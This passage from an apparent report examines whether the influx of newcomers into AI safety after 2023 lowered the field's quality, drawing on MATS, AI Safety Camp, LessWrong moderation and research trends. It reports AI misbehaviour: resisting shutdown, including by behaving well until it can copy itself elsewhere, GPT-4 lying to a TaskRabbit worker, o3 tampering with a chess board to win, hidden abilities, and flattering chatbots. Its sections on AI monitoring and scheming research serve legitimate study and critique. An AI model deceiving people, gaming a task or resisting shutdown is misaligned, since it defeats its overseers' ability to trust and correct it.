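MATS may also have taught less. The fellow who attended twice recalled that MATS required the 2023 cohort to take an online course on AI safety fundamentals before the programme, but had dropped the requirement by 2025. If so, some of the 2025 fellows who couldn't explain the case for existential risk might have been able to after a few weeks of reading.

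### What Habryka and Kidd still disagree about

Habryka cares most about understanding and commitment, while Kidd's evidence is mostly about technical skill, so both could be right about the trend each describes. They also disagree about how much a loss of understanding matters, and data about fellows can't settle that.

The remaining factual disagreement is over how many fellows can explain why AI might be an existential risk. The fellow who attended twice proposed a test that could settle this. Applicants would have to explain, without internet access, why a system trained by trial and error might start to seek power, or why training might give an AI strange preferences. MATS could find out whether understanding was falling by giving every cohort such questions at the end of the programme and having someone mark the answers without knowing the year.

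The test would work less well for admissions, because applicants would soon learn the expected answers. Critics of the proposal also said understanding shouldn't be a requirement. One argued that the field now has more good ideas than people to carry them out, and that someone can build useful research tools without believing in existential risk. Others replied that people who don't care about the risk will tend to move to better-paid work on making AI more powerful.

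### Memory and chance meetings

Early cohorts have had several more years than recent ones to produce successful people, so they can look better in memory than they did at the time. In the same thread, Kidd reminded Neel Nanda that he'd had relatively few papers and little mentoring experience when MATS first approached him about mentoring. Kidd now considers him one of the most influential mentors and researchers in the field.

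A visitor to a larger cohort may also meet fewer excellent fellows, even if the cohort has more of them. If 10 of 60 fellows are excellent, a visitor who talks to 20 fellows will meet about three excellent ones. If 12 of 98 are excellent, the same visitor will meet only two or three. Kidd said "connectors", his word for people who create new research directions, had similarly become a smaller share of each cohort, but he thought their total number had generally increased.

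Habryka may also have known the early fellows better. The summer 2022 cohort worked in an office run by Lightcone, Habryka's organisation, according to the commenter who suggested that MATS had used up its best-prepared applicants. If he saw those fellows every day but met later ones mostly at events, he would have had more chances to learn what the early ones understood.

People in the field also misremember simple facts. In an online discussion, a former participant in another programme recalled that MATS accepted around 3% of applicants in 2023, but the true rate was 15%. Impressions of quality are much harder to check than an acceptance rate.

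Both sides also had motives that could have biased their judgments. Kidd raises money for MATS and was arguing that the field should grow. Habryka had just argued publicly that growth attracts people who learn to game the selection process, and a fall in quality would support that argument.

### AI Safety Camp

In January 2024, insiders had a similar dispute about AI Safety Camp, a part-time online programme in which teams work on research projects. The camp has run since 2018 and is less selective than MATS. In *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, Remmelt and Linsefors (2024) appealed for donations because they had no money to run another camp. The ninth camp had just begun, with 130 participants on 26 projects.

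Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, thought there was a more than 30% chance that funders had good reason to turn down AI Safety Camp. He had heard from colleagues that the camp used to be good, but strong applicants could now go to MATS or straight to an AI company. Only two of the papers listed from its projects dated from 2022 or later, and neither had appeared at a top conference. He also questioned whether Remmelt Ellen, one of the organisers, could tell good research from bad.

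A former participant, who had given the camp €5,000, replied that the list had only eight papers, so the rate had hardly dropped. The numbers support this. If eight papers were spread at random over the six years from 2018 to 2023, two or fewer would fall in the last two years about 47% of the time. The later teams had also had less time to publish. The donor credited the 2022 camp with starting their career, and said that about four of the six people on their team at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had attended one of the camps.

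Linda Linsefors, the other organiser, agreed with Kwa that the camp's participants were less talented on average than those at MATS. She said this was deliberate, because a lower bar lets in good people whom selective programmes miss. She argued that anyone who thinks only selective programmes are worth running must believe both that only top talent matters and that those programmes never reject anyone worth accepting. Some camp participants later got into MATS, which she took as evidence that MATS's selection misses some good people at first.

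She and Ellen chose projects independently, and she had chosen most of them. She accepted any project with a reasonable plan, a credible account of how it would reduce risk from AI, and no serious danger of doing harm. She thought the solution to alignment might be something nobody had thought of yet, so people should be free to follow their own ideas. One participant in the previous camp had told her they regretted joining, but she regularly met others who had found it useful.

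Kwa and Linsefors mostly disagreed about whether the average participant or the number of good researchers matters more. The organisers cited a preliminary estimate, from an assessment they had commissioned, that the camp produced one new AI safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 spent. Kwa objected that a few researchers produce most of the value, so counting new researchers could be misleading. Linsefors agreed that this was important and said some of the camp's alumni had been very successful, but she was unsure how many would have succeeded without it.

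Linsefors also pointed to evaluations that the organisers hadn't commissioned, including *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*, for which an independent researcher interviewed a sample of participants and mentors. The interviewer liked the camp but thought its exact benefits depended on the details. Teams spent only about a hundred hours on their projects, so it isn't surprising that they published few papers.

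Habryka assessed the camp for the Long-Term Future Fund and recommended against funding it. He judged the people who applied to lead projects, probably for the 2023 camp, to be much weaker than applicants in earlier years. He came to expect much less from any camp after 2021.

The 2023 surge was probably not the main cause. Camps usually start early in the year, so most of these project leaders had likely applied before ChatGPT's release or within weeks of it. Better explanations are competition from MATS and the camp's decision to rely more on project leaders who were not established mentors. A programme can get worse while the field as a whole gets better if the strongest people go to other programmes.

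### Researchers and employers

*Big Picture AI Safety* is based on interviews with 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, during the surge and just after it. They were chosen for their seniority and varied opinions and backgrounds, and partly because they were easy to reach. All of them took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from MIRI was available, so the interviews leave out the part of the field most likely to agree with Habryka about theory and strategy.

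One interview question was whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. Nine people complained about too much reliance on theoretical arguments and eight about insularity. Recruiting weak newcomers wasn't a common answer. The interviewer didn't ask about newcomers directly, so some of the 17 interviewees may have worried about them without saying so, but it can't have been the first mistake most of them thought of.

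Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, recalled people in the field complaining that too many stupid or irrational newcomers were flooding in and that AI safety was no longer as much fun. She thought that rationalists had kept the community closed on purpose. Her account is second-hand, and she is a critic of the people she describes, but it suggests that some insiders already looked down on newcomers by early 2024. Their loss of enjoyment could also have led them to underrate the newcomers.

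Four of the experts said that many people in AI safety don't think for themselves. Alex Turner complained of "hero worship" towards a few leading thinkers, and Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer without realising it. These complaints were mostly about the culture before the surge. Some early members may have been able to recite the case for existential risk without having examined it, so fluency is an imperfect measure of understanding. Seven of the experts broadly accepted the standard version of that case, in which an AI system with the wrong goals takes over, and two explicitly rejected it.

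Employers describe a different problem. In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research, which runs the fellowship. They said that many talented junior people were entering the field, but that there were too few senior researchers to supervise them. Organisations therefore hired only people who needed little supervision, and relied heavily on references from researchers they trusted. As a result, a capable newcomer can be rejected repeatedly for lacking a well-known referee or experience of working alone.

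MATS turned away most of the people who offered to mentor its winter 2026 cohort, which seems to conflict with this shortage. But supervising a fellow for three months, at MATS's expense, is a much smaller commitment than managing a permanent employee, and some of the rejected mentors may have lacked the experience employers wanted.

Some employers also said that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish independent researchers from people who do well only under close supervision. If they are right, MATS fellows could get high mentor ratings without being able to work independently. Research taste was perhaps the most important skill and the hardest to develop. Employers mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly, which supports Kidd's account of what mentors value. But most of the technical organisations expected AI to do more of this work within two years, and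 people who can create new research directions to become more valuable. The skills whose decline worries Habryka may therefore soon be in greater demand.

MATS chose the organisations using its own knowledge of the field, and Teichman reported impressions rather than counts. MATS also benefits from the finding that fellowships are an important route into jobs, since it asked for donations in the same report. Nobody compared recent applicants with those from before the surge, so these interviews show what employers lack but not whether newcomers got worse.

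### Experienced people from other fields

Another set of interviews, published in 2026, covered 18 experienced professionals trying to move into AI safety and seven people who lead organisations or recruit for them. The professionals had worked for 15 years on average, in areas such as technology, law, policy and healthcare. Most of them came forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers about problems with hiring, so people who had struggled to get in were probably overrepresented.

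Employers' views of these applicants were mixed. One organisation received 670 applications for a single job. A hiring manager said that at least 20 candidates in each round immediately looked qualified to advance, and another leader was very impressed by applicants' experience running operations. But some applicants couldn't discuss the experience listed on their own CVs, and at one organisation, people with impressive careers did surprisingly badly in trial work.

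Five of the people involved in hiring described questions about values that mainly tested familiarity with the community, such as which events someone had attended or whether they knew its vocabulary. An experienced lawyer who became worried about AI in 2023 could fail those questions despite understanding the risk well, while a student who had spent a year in a campus group might pass them without having thought hard about it. If other assessors rely on similar signs, some of what insiders describe as a fall in quality may be newcomers' unfamiliarity with the community.

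Many of the professionals were clearly committed. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs to make the move while supporting families, and most had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences. Seven no longer felt able to invest in the move. When people like these give up, the field loses some of its most committed newcomers, while younger applicants with fewer financial responsibilities can afford to keep applying.

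## What happened on LessWrong when new users arrived

Courses and fellowships keep records mainly of the people they admit. LessWrong, where much of the field's public discussion takes place, lets anyone open an account and submit a post, so its moderators saw newcomers whom no programme had selected. They weren't representative of new researchers, because many forum users never apply for a job or fellowship and many capable engineers never post. The moderators also noticed that some first-time writers in 2023 were long-standing readers who had begun to post because AI now felt urgent.

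### The announcement of April 2023

On 4 April 2023, LessWrong's moderators wrote in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy* that many new users were joining more out of "interest in discussing AI" than attachment to the site's standards of argument. They thought this shift had begun a few years earlier but had become much more extreme in the previous few months. They expected users to know the principles in the Sequences, a series of essays on reasoning by Eliezer Yudkowsky that runs to about half a million words.

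In the comments, a moderator said the team had acted because of the number of people signing up and because new submissions were getting worse. The moderator had been downvoting many more posts than before. Traffic to the site had also doubled in a year, but most readers never write anything.

Things may have looked worse than they were because the moderators were judging newcomers during an unusually bad few weeks. Yudkowsky had just published an article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, and people were arriving to call the site's users a doomsday cult. The moderators were also preparing for future growth. In working notes dated 12 April, one of them wrote that the team had debated whether numbers like these would double or grow fivefold by the end of the year, and wanted to act before the problems became obvious.

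### "We can just unplug it"

One recurring objection was that a computer can't do much harm because people can always unplug it. The usual reply is that an AI system pursuing almost any goal will do worse at it if someone switches it off. A capable enough system would therefore have a reason to prevent that, perhaps by behaving well until it had copied itself elsewhere. One participant in the discussion said the site's users had already spent hundreds or thousands of hours on the unplugging argument.

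The reply may be wrong, and a new user could have written a good post attacking it, for instance by working out how quickly a data centre's operators could find and stop every copy of a system. The moderators said they welcomed criticism of the site's basic assumptions from people who understood why others held them. They wanted to keep out posts by people who didn't know a reply existed.

One moderator advised newcomers whose first post fell short to read for about 16 hours, think hard about one open question for about four, and then write another post. The moderator thought this would be enough work for the team to judge whether someone was likely to contribute.

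### How the moderators filtered new users

LessWrong made two quick changes first. It required users to have a minimum amount of karma, the net total of votes other people have given their writing, before they could vote. It also hid comments from new users until a moderator approved them. One long-time reader who had only ever voted wrote a first comment partly to earn the karma to keep voting.

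The moderators also began to reject more first posts. Previously, they had often approved weak posts and then downvoted them. Their draft list of reasons for rejection included ignoring well-known replies, reasoning badly, being hard to follow, saying very little and being rude. They held posts about AI to a higher standard because there were so many. They planned and later built a public page of rejected posts and comments, usually with a reason for each, so that others could check their decisions.

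For a while, one moderator wanted to reject nearly all introductory questions about AI, but later felt that the site shouldn't exclude beginners completely. The team instead directed beginners to open threads for such questions, where experienced users could answer if they wanted to.

In June, Raemon (2023), one of the moderators, described a further measure in *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong*. Under the version in force in January 2025, anyone with less than 5 karma could write three comments a day and two posts a week. Anyone with −1 or less could write one comment a day and one post every two weeks. Further limits depended on the votes on a user's last 20 posts and comments, and the stricter ones applied only if several people had downvoted the user. Raemon based the thresholds on the team's experience checking about 20 posts and comments a day from newer users.

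### Did readers see worse posts?

The working notes of 12 April set out a scale for submissions, with spam at level 0, reasonably well-written or at least earnest text at level 2, questions and ideas beyond the introductory stage at level 4, and the work of top researchers at level 7. Until then, the moderators had approved almost everything at level 2 or above. According to the notes, the bar would probably move to somewhere between 2.5 and 4, and rise further if many more people arrived. Because the bar depended partly on the number of newcomers, a rise in rejections doesn't by itself show that their quality had fallen.

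Suppose 100 people submit first posts, 20 at each quality level from 1 to 5, and the moderators accept level 2 and above. They reject 20 posts, and the 80 they publish average 3.5. Then publicity brings in a weaker group of 100, with 40, 25, 15, 12 and 8 posts at levels 1 to 5, and the moderators raise the bar to level 3. They reject 65 posts, and the 35 they publish average 3.8. The average published post has improved even though the average submission has fallen from 3.0 to 2.2. Almost half of the rise in rejections comes from the higher bar, which would have excluded 40 of the original 100 posts instead of 20.

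LessWrong's moderators saw weaker submissions and raised their standards, but there is no good measure of whether the posts that reached readers got worse. Some readers thought they had. One said that holding back new users' comments would have made the site much better over the previous two weeks, and another reported skimming more because of low-quality posts. Both were replying to an announcement about falling standards, which may have influenced what they remembered. A third said that average quality had been falling for years, which would mean the decline began before ChatGPT.

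It is also unclear how much the new rules helped. About a year later, someone asked whether rate limits had improved anything the team cared about. A moderator replied that the team hadn't written up any results, and that the effect seemed fairly small and was hard to separate from everything else that had changed.

A better test could use first posts that should still be on the site. Moderators used to publish weak ones and downvote them, so many should still be visible, and later ones should be on the page of rejected submissions. Someone could take a random sample of first posts from 2022 and 2023, including rejected ones, remove the dates and votes, and ask several people to grade them. Comparing the grades of all submissions across the two years would show whether the pool had got worse, and doing the same for only the published ones would show whether readers would have noticed a difference.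 Deleted posts would leave some gaps, especially from the weeks before the rejection page existed.

### Objections to the limits

Portia, a user who also worked in academia, thought a high bar for new users would keep out people who had useful knowledge from other fields but hadn't read the site's essays. She pointed out that LessWrong users complain when academics ignore them for lacking degrees and peer-reviewed papers, and were doing much the same to outsiders. The site's background reading was also long, scattered and partly out of date. A moderator answered that explaining the basics is manageable when regulars greatly outnumber newcomers, but not when newcomers threaten to overwhelm them, which is the Eternal September argument applied to a single forum.

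Other users complained that the limits were unpredictable. One had earned nearly 1,000 karma from nearly 900 comments when moderators limited him to one comment a day in April 2023. They told him that most people didn't find his comments helpful enough, and that the limit itself was his warning. He called the explanation "astonishingly vague". The moderators thought roughly one point per comment was low for the amount of attention his comments took up.

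The automatic system made some mistakes too. A user, bhauth, found that a strong downvote from the other person in an argument could be enough to trigger a limit. The rule requiring several downvoters gave little protection, because anyone who writes a lot will already have a few. Bhauth advised limited users to write comments that nobody would vote on, so that the unpopular ones would no longer be among their 20 most recent comments. Raemon looked at bhauth's history and agreed that the system probably shouldn't have limited them. The team later restricted the escalating limits to users with negative total karma.

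Raemon admitted that votes aren't neutral between opinions. In his experience, weak posts tend to gain a few votes if they agree with the site's usual views and lose a few if they disagree. A rule based on karma will therefore restrict mediocre dissenters more than equally mediocre users who agree. He argued that good dissent does very well, and gave two famous examples, by Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano. But the site's readers already knew both men well, so their success is little evidence of how readers would treat an informed stranger.

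Oliver Habryka, who leads the team, wrote that he tried to be more lenient towards people who disagreed with him but felt free to judge how they reasoned, including whether they were willing to speak in probabilities. That standard could exclude a competent lawyer or engineer who argues the way their profession does. He also thought that moderators owed long-standing users an explanation but mostly didn't owe newcomers one. The public complaints come largely from people who were already using the site, and someone who gave up after one rejected post probably wouldn't have left a complaint.

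### Machine-written posts

By 2025, the moderators were dealing with a different problem, text written by large language models (LLMs). In *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* (March 2025), they told users not to submit such text with little or no editing. Anyone using a model to help with writing had to add substantial value, vouch for every claim, and spend at least a minute on every 50 words. The moderators later barred first-time writers from using any LLM-written text.

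A moderator said LessWrong was getting four or five machine-written posts a day, and that they were "very evidently much worse" than the others. That comparison covers only the posts the moderators recognised as machine-written, and they would have counted a good one that got past them as human. They had a few minutes for each new user and relied partly on style, which another comment said had become a much less reliable clue in the previous month or two.

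The rule also affected people who weren't trying to avoid work. One non-native speaker, who said the ideas were entirely their own, used a language model to check grammar and technical terms and worried about sounding like a machine. A moderator regretted the unfairness but said the team had no time to investigate why each person had used a model.

LessWrong changed its rules again in 2026, in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*. Writers could now include machine-written passages if they put them in labelled blocks, but a new user's post was unlikely to be approved if it consisted largely of such blocks. Detection software rejected posts with too much unlabelled machine text, and the team extended this check from new users to established ones. One critic feared that the software would reject human writing and that scrupulous people would give up useful tools while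 others kept using them. A moderator replied that the new rules were more permissive in almost every respect.

The Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, had already copied LessWrong's rate limits, partly because new users were posting a lot of poor machine-written text. It then asked authors to disclose their use of language models, but some disclosed uses that didn't matter and others falsely claimed to have edited heavily. In July 2026, the forum switched to automatic labels for posts that were partly, mostly or almost entirely machine-written. Readers can decide whether to read labelled posts, although moderators can make bad ones less visible.

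Machine-written posts make it hard to compare recent newcomers with those of 2023. Suppose the site received 20 first posts a week in 2023 and rejected eight of them, or 40%. In 2025, it receives 20 posts of the same quality plus 30 written by machines, and rejects eight of the 20 and 29 of the 30. The rejection rate has risen to 74%, even though the posts people wrote themselves are no worse. Removing all the machine-written posts wouldn't leave a comparable group either, because some people who submitted them in 2025 would have written their own in 2023.

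Language models also bring in newcomers whose arrival may have little to do with the publicity of 2023. In the discussion of the 2025 policy, one person claimed to have reached mutual enlightenment with AI systems and asked how to publish the results. Another user replied that flattering chatbots had recently been persuading many people that they had made great discoveries. Models can also turn a confused argument into tidy paragraphs, so moderators can no longer learn as much from how well a stranger writes. A comparison of first posts would be most reliable if it stopped in 2023, although a few users were already pasting in chatbot answers that year.

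## Whether newcomers changed the research itself

Bad forum posts by newcomers may never affect how anyone does research, but if weak newcomers lowered the field's standards, its papers and choice of problems should eventually get worse. Critics complain about both, though many of their complaints are about people and habits that predate ChatGPT.

### Papers and citations

By mid-2026, MATS credited its 527 alumni with more than 200 publications and 12,300 citations, or about 0.4 publications per person and 60 citations per publication. Most fellows in several cohorts had published something, so many must have written papers together. MATS doesn't split the totals by cohort, so readers can't use them to compare the quality of earlier and later fellows' work.

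An average of 60 citations per paper could come mostly from a few papers. If five papers had 1,500 citations each, the other 195 would average about 23. Citation counts also depend on how many researchers are publishing. Stephen McAleese estimated that the number of technical researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025, so a new paper may now collect more citations than an equally good one did before the surge.

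Counting papers at peer-reviewed conferences has a different flaw, because researchers changed where they published. Mechanistic interpretability, for example, tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by working out what its internal parts compute. Until mid-2023, most of this research appeared on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops, according to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024). Some people argued against publishing it, in case it helped companies build more dangerous systems. If a group writes 50 pieces a year, and conferences accept 40% of what it submits, then submitting five pieces in 2022 and 25 in 2024 raises its count of accepted papers from two to ten, even though the research is no better.

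Many researchers outside universities don't submit papers to conferences. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he considers far too slow. David Krueger asked researchers outside academia why they avoided machine learning conferences. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to reach, didn't know how to write conference papers, or were too busy. Companies also hold work back. A former OpenAI employee said that policy, communications and legal staff there searched papers for unflattering implications, and that this affected which projects people took on.

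Research can also rank among the field's most successful by citations yet be missing from a count of accepted papers. One example is the research on whether AI systems secretly pursue goals of their own, which Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) criticised in *Lessons from a Chimp*. AI safety researchers had cited many of these papers widely, but as far as the critics could tell, none of the main ones had been through formal peer review.

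Replications would be more informative than either count. Summerfield and colleagues praise researchers in this area for releasing their data and code, which would let others rerun a random sample of experiments from 2021 and 2024 and see how many results replicate.

### Wentworth's streetlight

John Wentworth thinks the field's main problem is its choice of questions. His essay *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) opens with the old joke about a drunk who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth claimed that most people in AI safety work on problems that are easy, whether or not solving them would help humanity survive. He wrote the essay to explain how this had happened, and referred readers who doubted the claim to earlier writing instead of arguing for it.

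Wentworth imagined two beginners, Alice and Bob. Alice studies how to get an AI system to report what it really knows, which is hard because the system might tamper with the sensors people use to check it. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to policy work. Bob studies debate, in which AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. He gets some small but visible results, so he continues and funders keep paying him. They can easily see that he has results but can't easily tell whether the results matter. Over time, most people left in the field are like Bob. Wentworth noted that this would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

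The same process works in a field of any size. Suppose 100 beginners split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one. After six months, 10% of the first group and 80% of the second have results, and only people with results get more funding. Five people remain on the hard problem and 40 on the easy one, so 89% work on the easy problem. If the intake triples, 15 and 120 people remain, and the share is still 89%. A surge changes the mix only if the newcomers choose differently or have different abilities. If people in the larger intake were half as likely to get results on the hard problem, the share working on the easy one would rise to 94%, but seven or eight people would remain on the hard problem, up from five before the surge.

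Wentworth did think ability mattered. In his account, most beginners glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to start, and turn to something easier before they really notice they are doing it. He thought those who do see a way to start have roughly the skill of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. He mainly blamed effective altruist student clubs, which he said recruited fairly ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. Another explanation he suggested was that company heads adopt whichever theory of safety lets them keep racing. Neither explanation requires the publicity of 2023, and in 2022 Open Philanthropy was already trying to bring more people into the field.

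In LessWrong's later review of posts from 2024, one user gave the essay −4 points. This reviewer said that Wentworth was wrong about checkable facts, including the technical backgrounds of MATS fellows, and that most of the essay complained that other researchers didn't share his taste for approaches resembling physics. Records partly support the reviewer on backgrounds, since 28% of fellows in winter 2023–24 had a doctorate or were studying for one. Another reviewer gave the essay +4 and found its account of recruitment insightful, but thought that people with good research taste can also do excellent work by following their curiosity.

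The critical reviewer also repeated AI researcher Leo Gao's point that most work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work anyway. If that is normal, a large amount of unimportant alignment research doesn't by itself show that anything went wrong after 2022.

### From theory to experiments

The commenter who objected when MATS dropped two mentors made a similar charge against it. In the comments under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Ryan Kidd added that one of the mentors seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a research fellow. Both mentors had substantial support from another fellowship, PIBBSS, and MATS had offered to help them hire. Kidd admitted that the choice of experts for the selection committee introduces some bias. The commenter thought that deferring to a committee was an easy way to avoid responsibility, though he credited Kidd and his colleagues with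 being willing to defend their research choices on the merits.

Experienced people made the decision, whoever was right about the two mentors. In summer 2026, people who chose the empirical track also made up a larger share of MATS offers than of applicants. This suggests, though only roughly, that MATS leans towards experiments more than its applicants do.

Usable language models are a more obvious cause of the shift. In 2015, people who worried about highly capable AI had no system to study that could hold a conversation or write a program, so most of what they could do was theory. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe many researchers moving to language models after GPT-3 and its successors. One of them was Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 while studying networks that recognise images. His team began publishing on language models in 2021, before ChatGPT.

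Some people in the field had also argued for more experiments. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* claims that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from trial and error, often through crude tricks, and expects alignment to work the same way. It doubts that Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, will solve the problem with mathematical proofs. The senior researchers who complained in *Big Picture AI Safety* about too much theory are unlikely to see newcomers' preference for experiments as a fall in quality.

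Solving easy problems can also help with dangerous AI. A commenter on Kidd's post gave the example of insecure computer code. Current models often write it carelessly, so nobody could tell if one did it on purpose. If developers trained away the careless mistakes, a deliberate one would stand out, and they could set their monitoring systems to react to weaker warning signs. The commenter estimated a more than 50% chance that ordinary methods, done well, would lead to trustworthy AI systems that could take over the safety research.

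Oliver Habryka replied that most training tasks of this kind would simply make AI systems more capable. He gave the example of someone selling a task about navigating Wikipedia as a way to reduce false statements. If he is right, a newcomer could do competent work that makes the world less safe. Critics and defenders could therefore agree about newcomers' abilities but disagree about whether the research had got worse.

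### Mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability attracted many newcomers and shows how an idea can spread through the field. One of its best-known findings is about how a language model continues a repeating sequence such as ABABA. Part of the model locates an earlier A and uses the B that followed it to help predict another B.

Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to an older group of researchers who had been studying the internal workings of language models since about 2016 and published mostly at language-processing conferences. They therefore have a stake in how much credit that work gets. They say Olah's approach was new for image networks, but that when his group turned to language models, it entered an area where others already had similar aims and methods. The newcomers' side discussed its work on forums that the older group rarely read, and each side could easily think the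 other wasn't interested.

Probes are an example of why it matters if people don't know the earlier work. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activity to detect something, such as whether a word is a noun. Ivan Wiryadi's BlueDot project on high-stakes conversations used probes. A noun probe may work because it has learned to recognise nouns itself, even if the model doesn't represent them. In 2018, researchers reported that probes could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Others then developed control tests. Someone who reinvents the probe without reading this work could skip the controls and report a false discovery.

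Many researchers also concentrated on one method, the sparse autoencoder. It breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, in the hope that each will have a single clear meaning. Anthropic published promising results with it in 2023, and Saphra and Wiegreffe list eleven follow-ups from 2024 alone. One came from Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, co-wrote another. The older group had been interested in similar methods since at least 2018.

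Mechanistic interpretability was also popular with newcomers. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked people who hadn't yet started a doctorate which topic excited them most in 2024, and they overwhelmingly chose it. They had good reasons to. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* calls it probably the most widely respected direction in the field, and charities linked to effective altruism had given it millions in grants. But Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest "misguided" and blamed Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them, according to Transformer. In 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was pulling back from some of its work in the area.

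These events suggest that beginners mostly followed established researchers and funders. A better test would compare the topics of newcomers' first papers with what established researchers were publishing in the same months. If established researchers took up those topics first, newcomers can't have started the rush, although they may have added to it.

### Who was rediscovering old methods?

Transformer describes frustration among language researchers at an influx of eager trainees who reinvent existing methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe, who collected the complaints behind this account, don't single out trainees. They say that MATS has been a key way into interpretability for people from outside machine learning, but they date this to 2021, before the surge.

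Two of the quoted critics named their targets. Yonatan Belinkov, a professor who helped found the main workshop for the older group, criticised a paper by Andy Zou, Hendrycks and others for ignoring about five years of relevant research. An anonymous Twitter user said that Anthropic should connect its work to existing mathematics. The other critics complained about unnamed papers or the community in general, so some may have had beginners in mind.

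Established researchers also passed on an incomplete history. Neel Nanda, who had worked on Anthropic's early papers about language models, wrote a popular guide in 2022 that credited a paper from that year with activation patching. This technique copies internal activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes, and others had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that popular guides often begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. A beginner who read everything on such a list could still miss about five years of research.

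According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the area, mechanistic researchers replied that their detailed explanations give deeper insight into how models behave. Saphra and Wiegreffe partly agree. Both groups have studied which words a model attends to, but the newer one more often confirms its findings by intervening in the model to see whether the behaviour changes. They also credit the newer group with popularising interpretability and bringing it energy and money, which helped the older researchers too.

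Some of the separation came from academic rules. Michael Saxon, one of the critics, complained that the language-processing conferences drove away early-career researchers by restricting how they could share drafts, a policy the conferences have since dropped. Nanda said in 2023 that he was rewriting one of his projects for peer review, partly to interest academics. Later that year he conceded on a panel that his side had barely engaged with the specialist venues for research on language models.

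### Research on scheming

Scheming means that an AI system secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. Summerfield and colleagues compare research on it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers raised chimpanzees almost as children and collected impressive anecdotes. Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, then reviewed recordings of his chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting him without realising it.

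The critics think scheming research also relies too much on anecdotes and too little on controls. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 described the model lying to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get past a CAPTCHA. People who repeated the story often left out that a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had browsed the web for the model. In another experiment, researchers told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous subjects, and it did. The researchers warned governments about models that hide their abilities, but the result could simply show that models follow instructions.

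Experiments on whether a model resists being switched off often give it conflicting goals, such as finishing a task no matter what and also shutting down. The critics proposed testing the same kind of conflict with a harmless story, in which a model might be told to recommend one dessert and then learn that another is better. If the model also wavers over the dessert, its wavering over shutdown may reflect contradictory instructions more than a desire to survive.

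Some of the findings hold up despite these objections. When researchers asked OpenAI's o3 model to play chess against a much stronger program, o3 tried to rewrite the board state in 74% of games. The critics agreed that this was cheating but objected that the researchers' definition of a hack also covered unexpected moves, which might just be bad ones.

The critique says that most of the papers come from a small, overlapping set of authors in a close community, and suggests that their worries about AI may make them too ready to see scheming. It doesn't blame newcomers. The organisations it names include OpenAI and Anthropic, which were at the centre of the field before the surge, and Apollo Research, which is a less clear case. In a discussion under Kidd's post about who should found organisations, one person asked whether Apollo had anyone highly experienced at the start. Someone named its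 chief operating officer, and another person replied that he didn't appear to have any experience in AI safety.

Newcomers may still have run some of these experiments, since fellowships place beginners with mentors at companies such as Anthropic. But a missing control group is poor evidence that a beginner did the work, because the ape researchers made similar mistakes and some of them were experienced psychologists. Summerfield and colleagues blame strong hopes, close social ties and the lack of a clear theory. Admitting only the most skilled applicants wouldn't fix any of these.

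Newcomers may even have improved the field's standards in this case. The critics work at Britain's AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023, so some of them are probably newcomers by this report's definition. They took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted better evidence for it, and a close community may need more people who do both.

### Will skill at running experiments keep its value?

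Recent MATS cohorts were chosen largely for their ability to carry out research, which may become less scarce as AI systems do more of the work. Kidd expected mentors to care more about strategy again as this happened. He also thought people who develop new theories would be in greater demand, because AI agents could test more of their ideas. Growing organisations, he thought, would need more people who can help others work well. Habryka doubted that Kidd's categories of researcher were real or captured what matters.

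Suppose one researcher tests 12 ideas a year, of which 5% prove useful, and another tests four, of which 20% do. Their output is similar, at 0.6 and 0.8 useful results a year. If AI lets each of them test 100 ideas a year, they produce 5 and 20 useful results. Speed no longer makes up for the first researcher's weaker research taste, even though that researcher is no worse than before. A programme that chose people for speed could therefore look misguided a few years later, even if it chose well for the jobs that existed at the time.

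The example assumes that good ideas don't run out and that checking results takes no time. In practice, someone has to notice when an automated experiment has measured the wrong thing or left out a control, and people who have run many experiments themselves are probably better at this. So some of the execution skill that MATS selects for could stay valuable for supervising AI.

Faster experiments would make Wentworth's selection problem worse, though. Bob could produce ten small results in the time one takes him now, and funders who judge him by visible output would have even more reason to keep paying him.

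## Activists who joined after 2023

It makes more sense to judge campaigners by whether their public claims are accurate, whether they stay non-violent and follow their own group's rules, whether they persist, and how the people they address respond. Research taste and coding skill are weak measures of their quality, because campaigners can change how outsiders see AI safety without running experiments.

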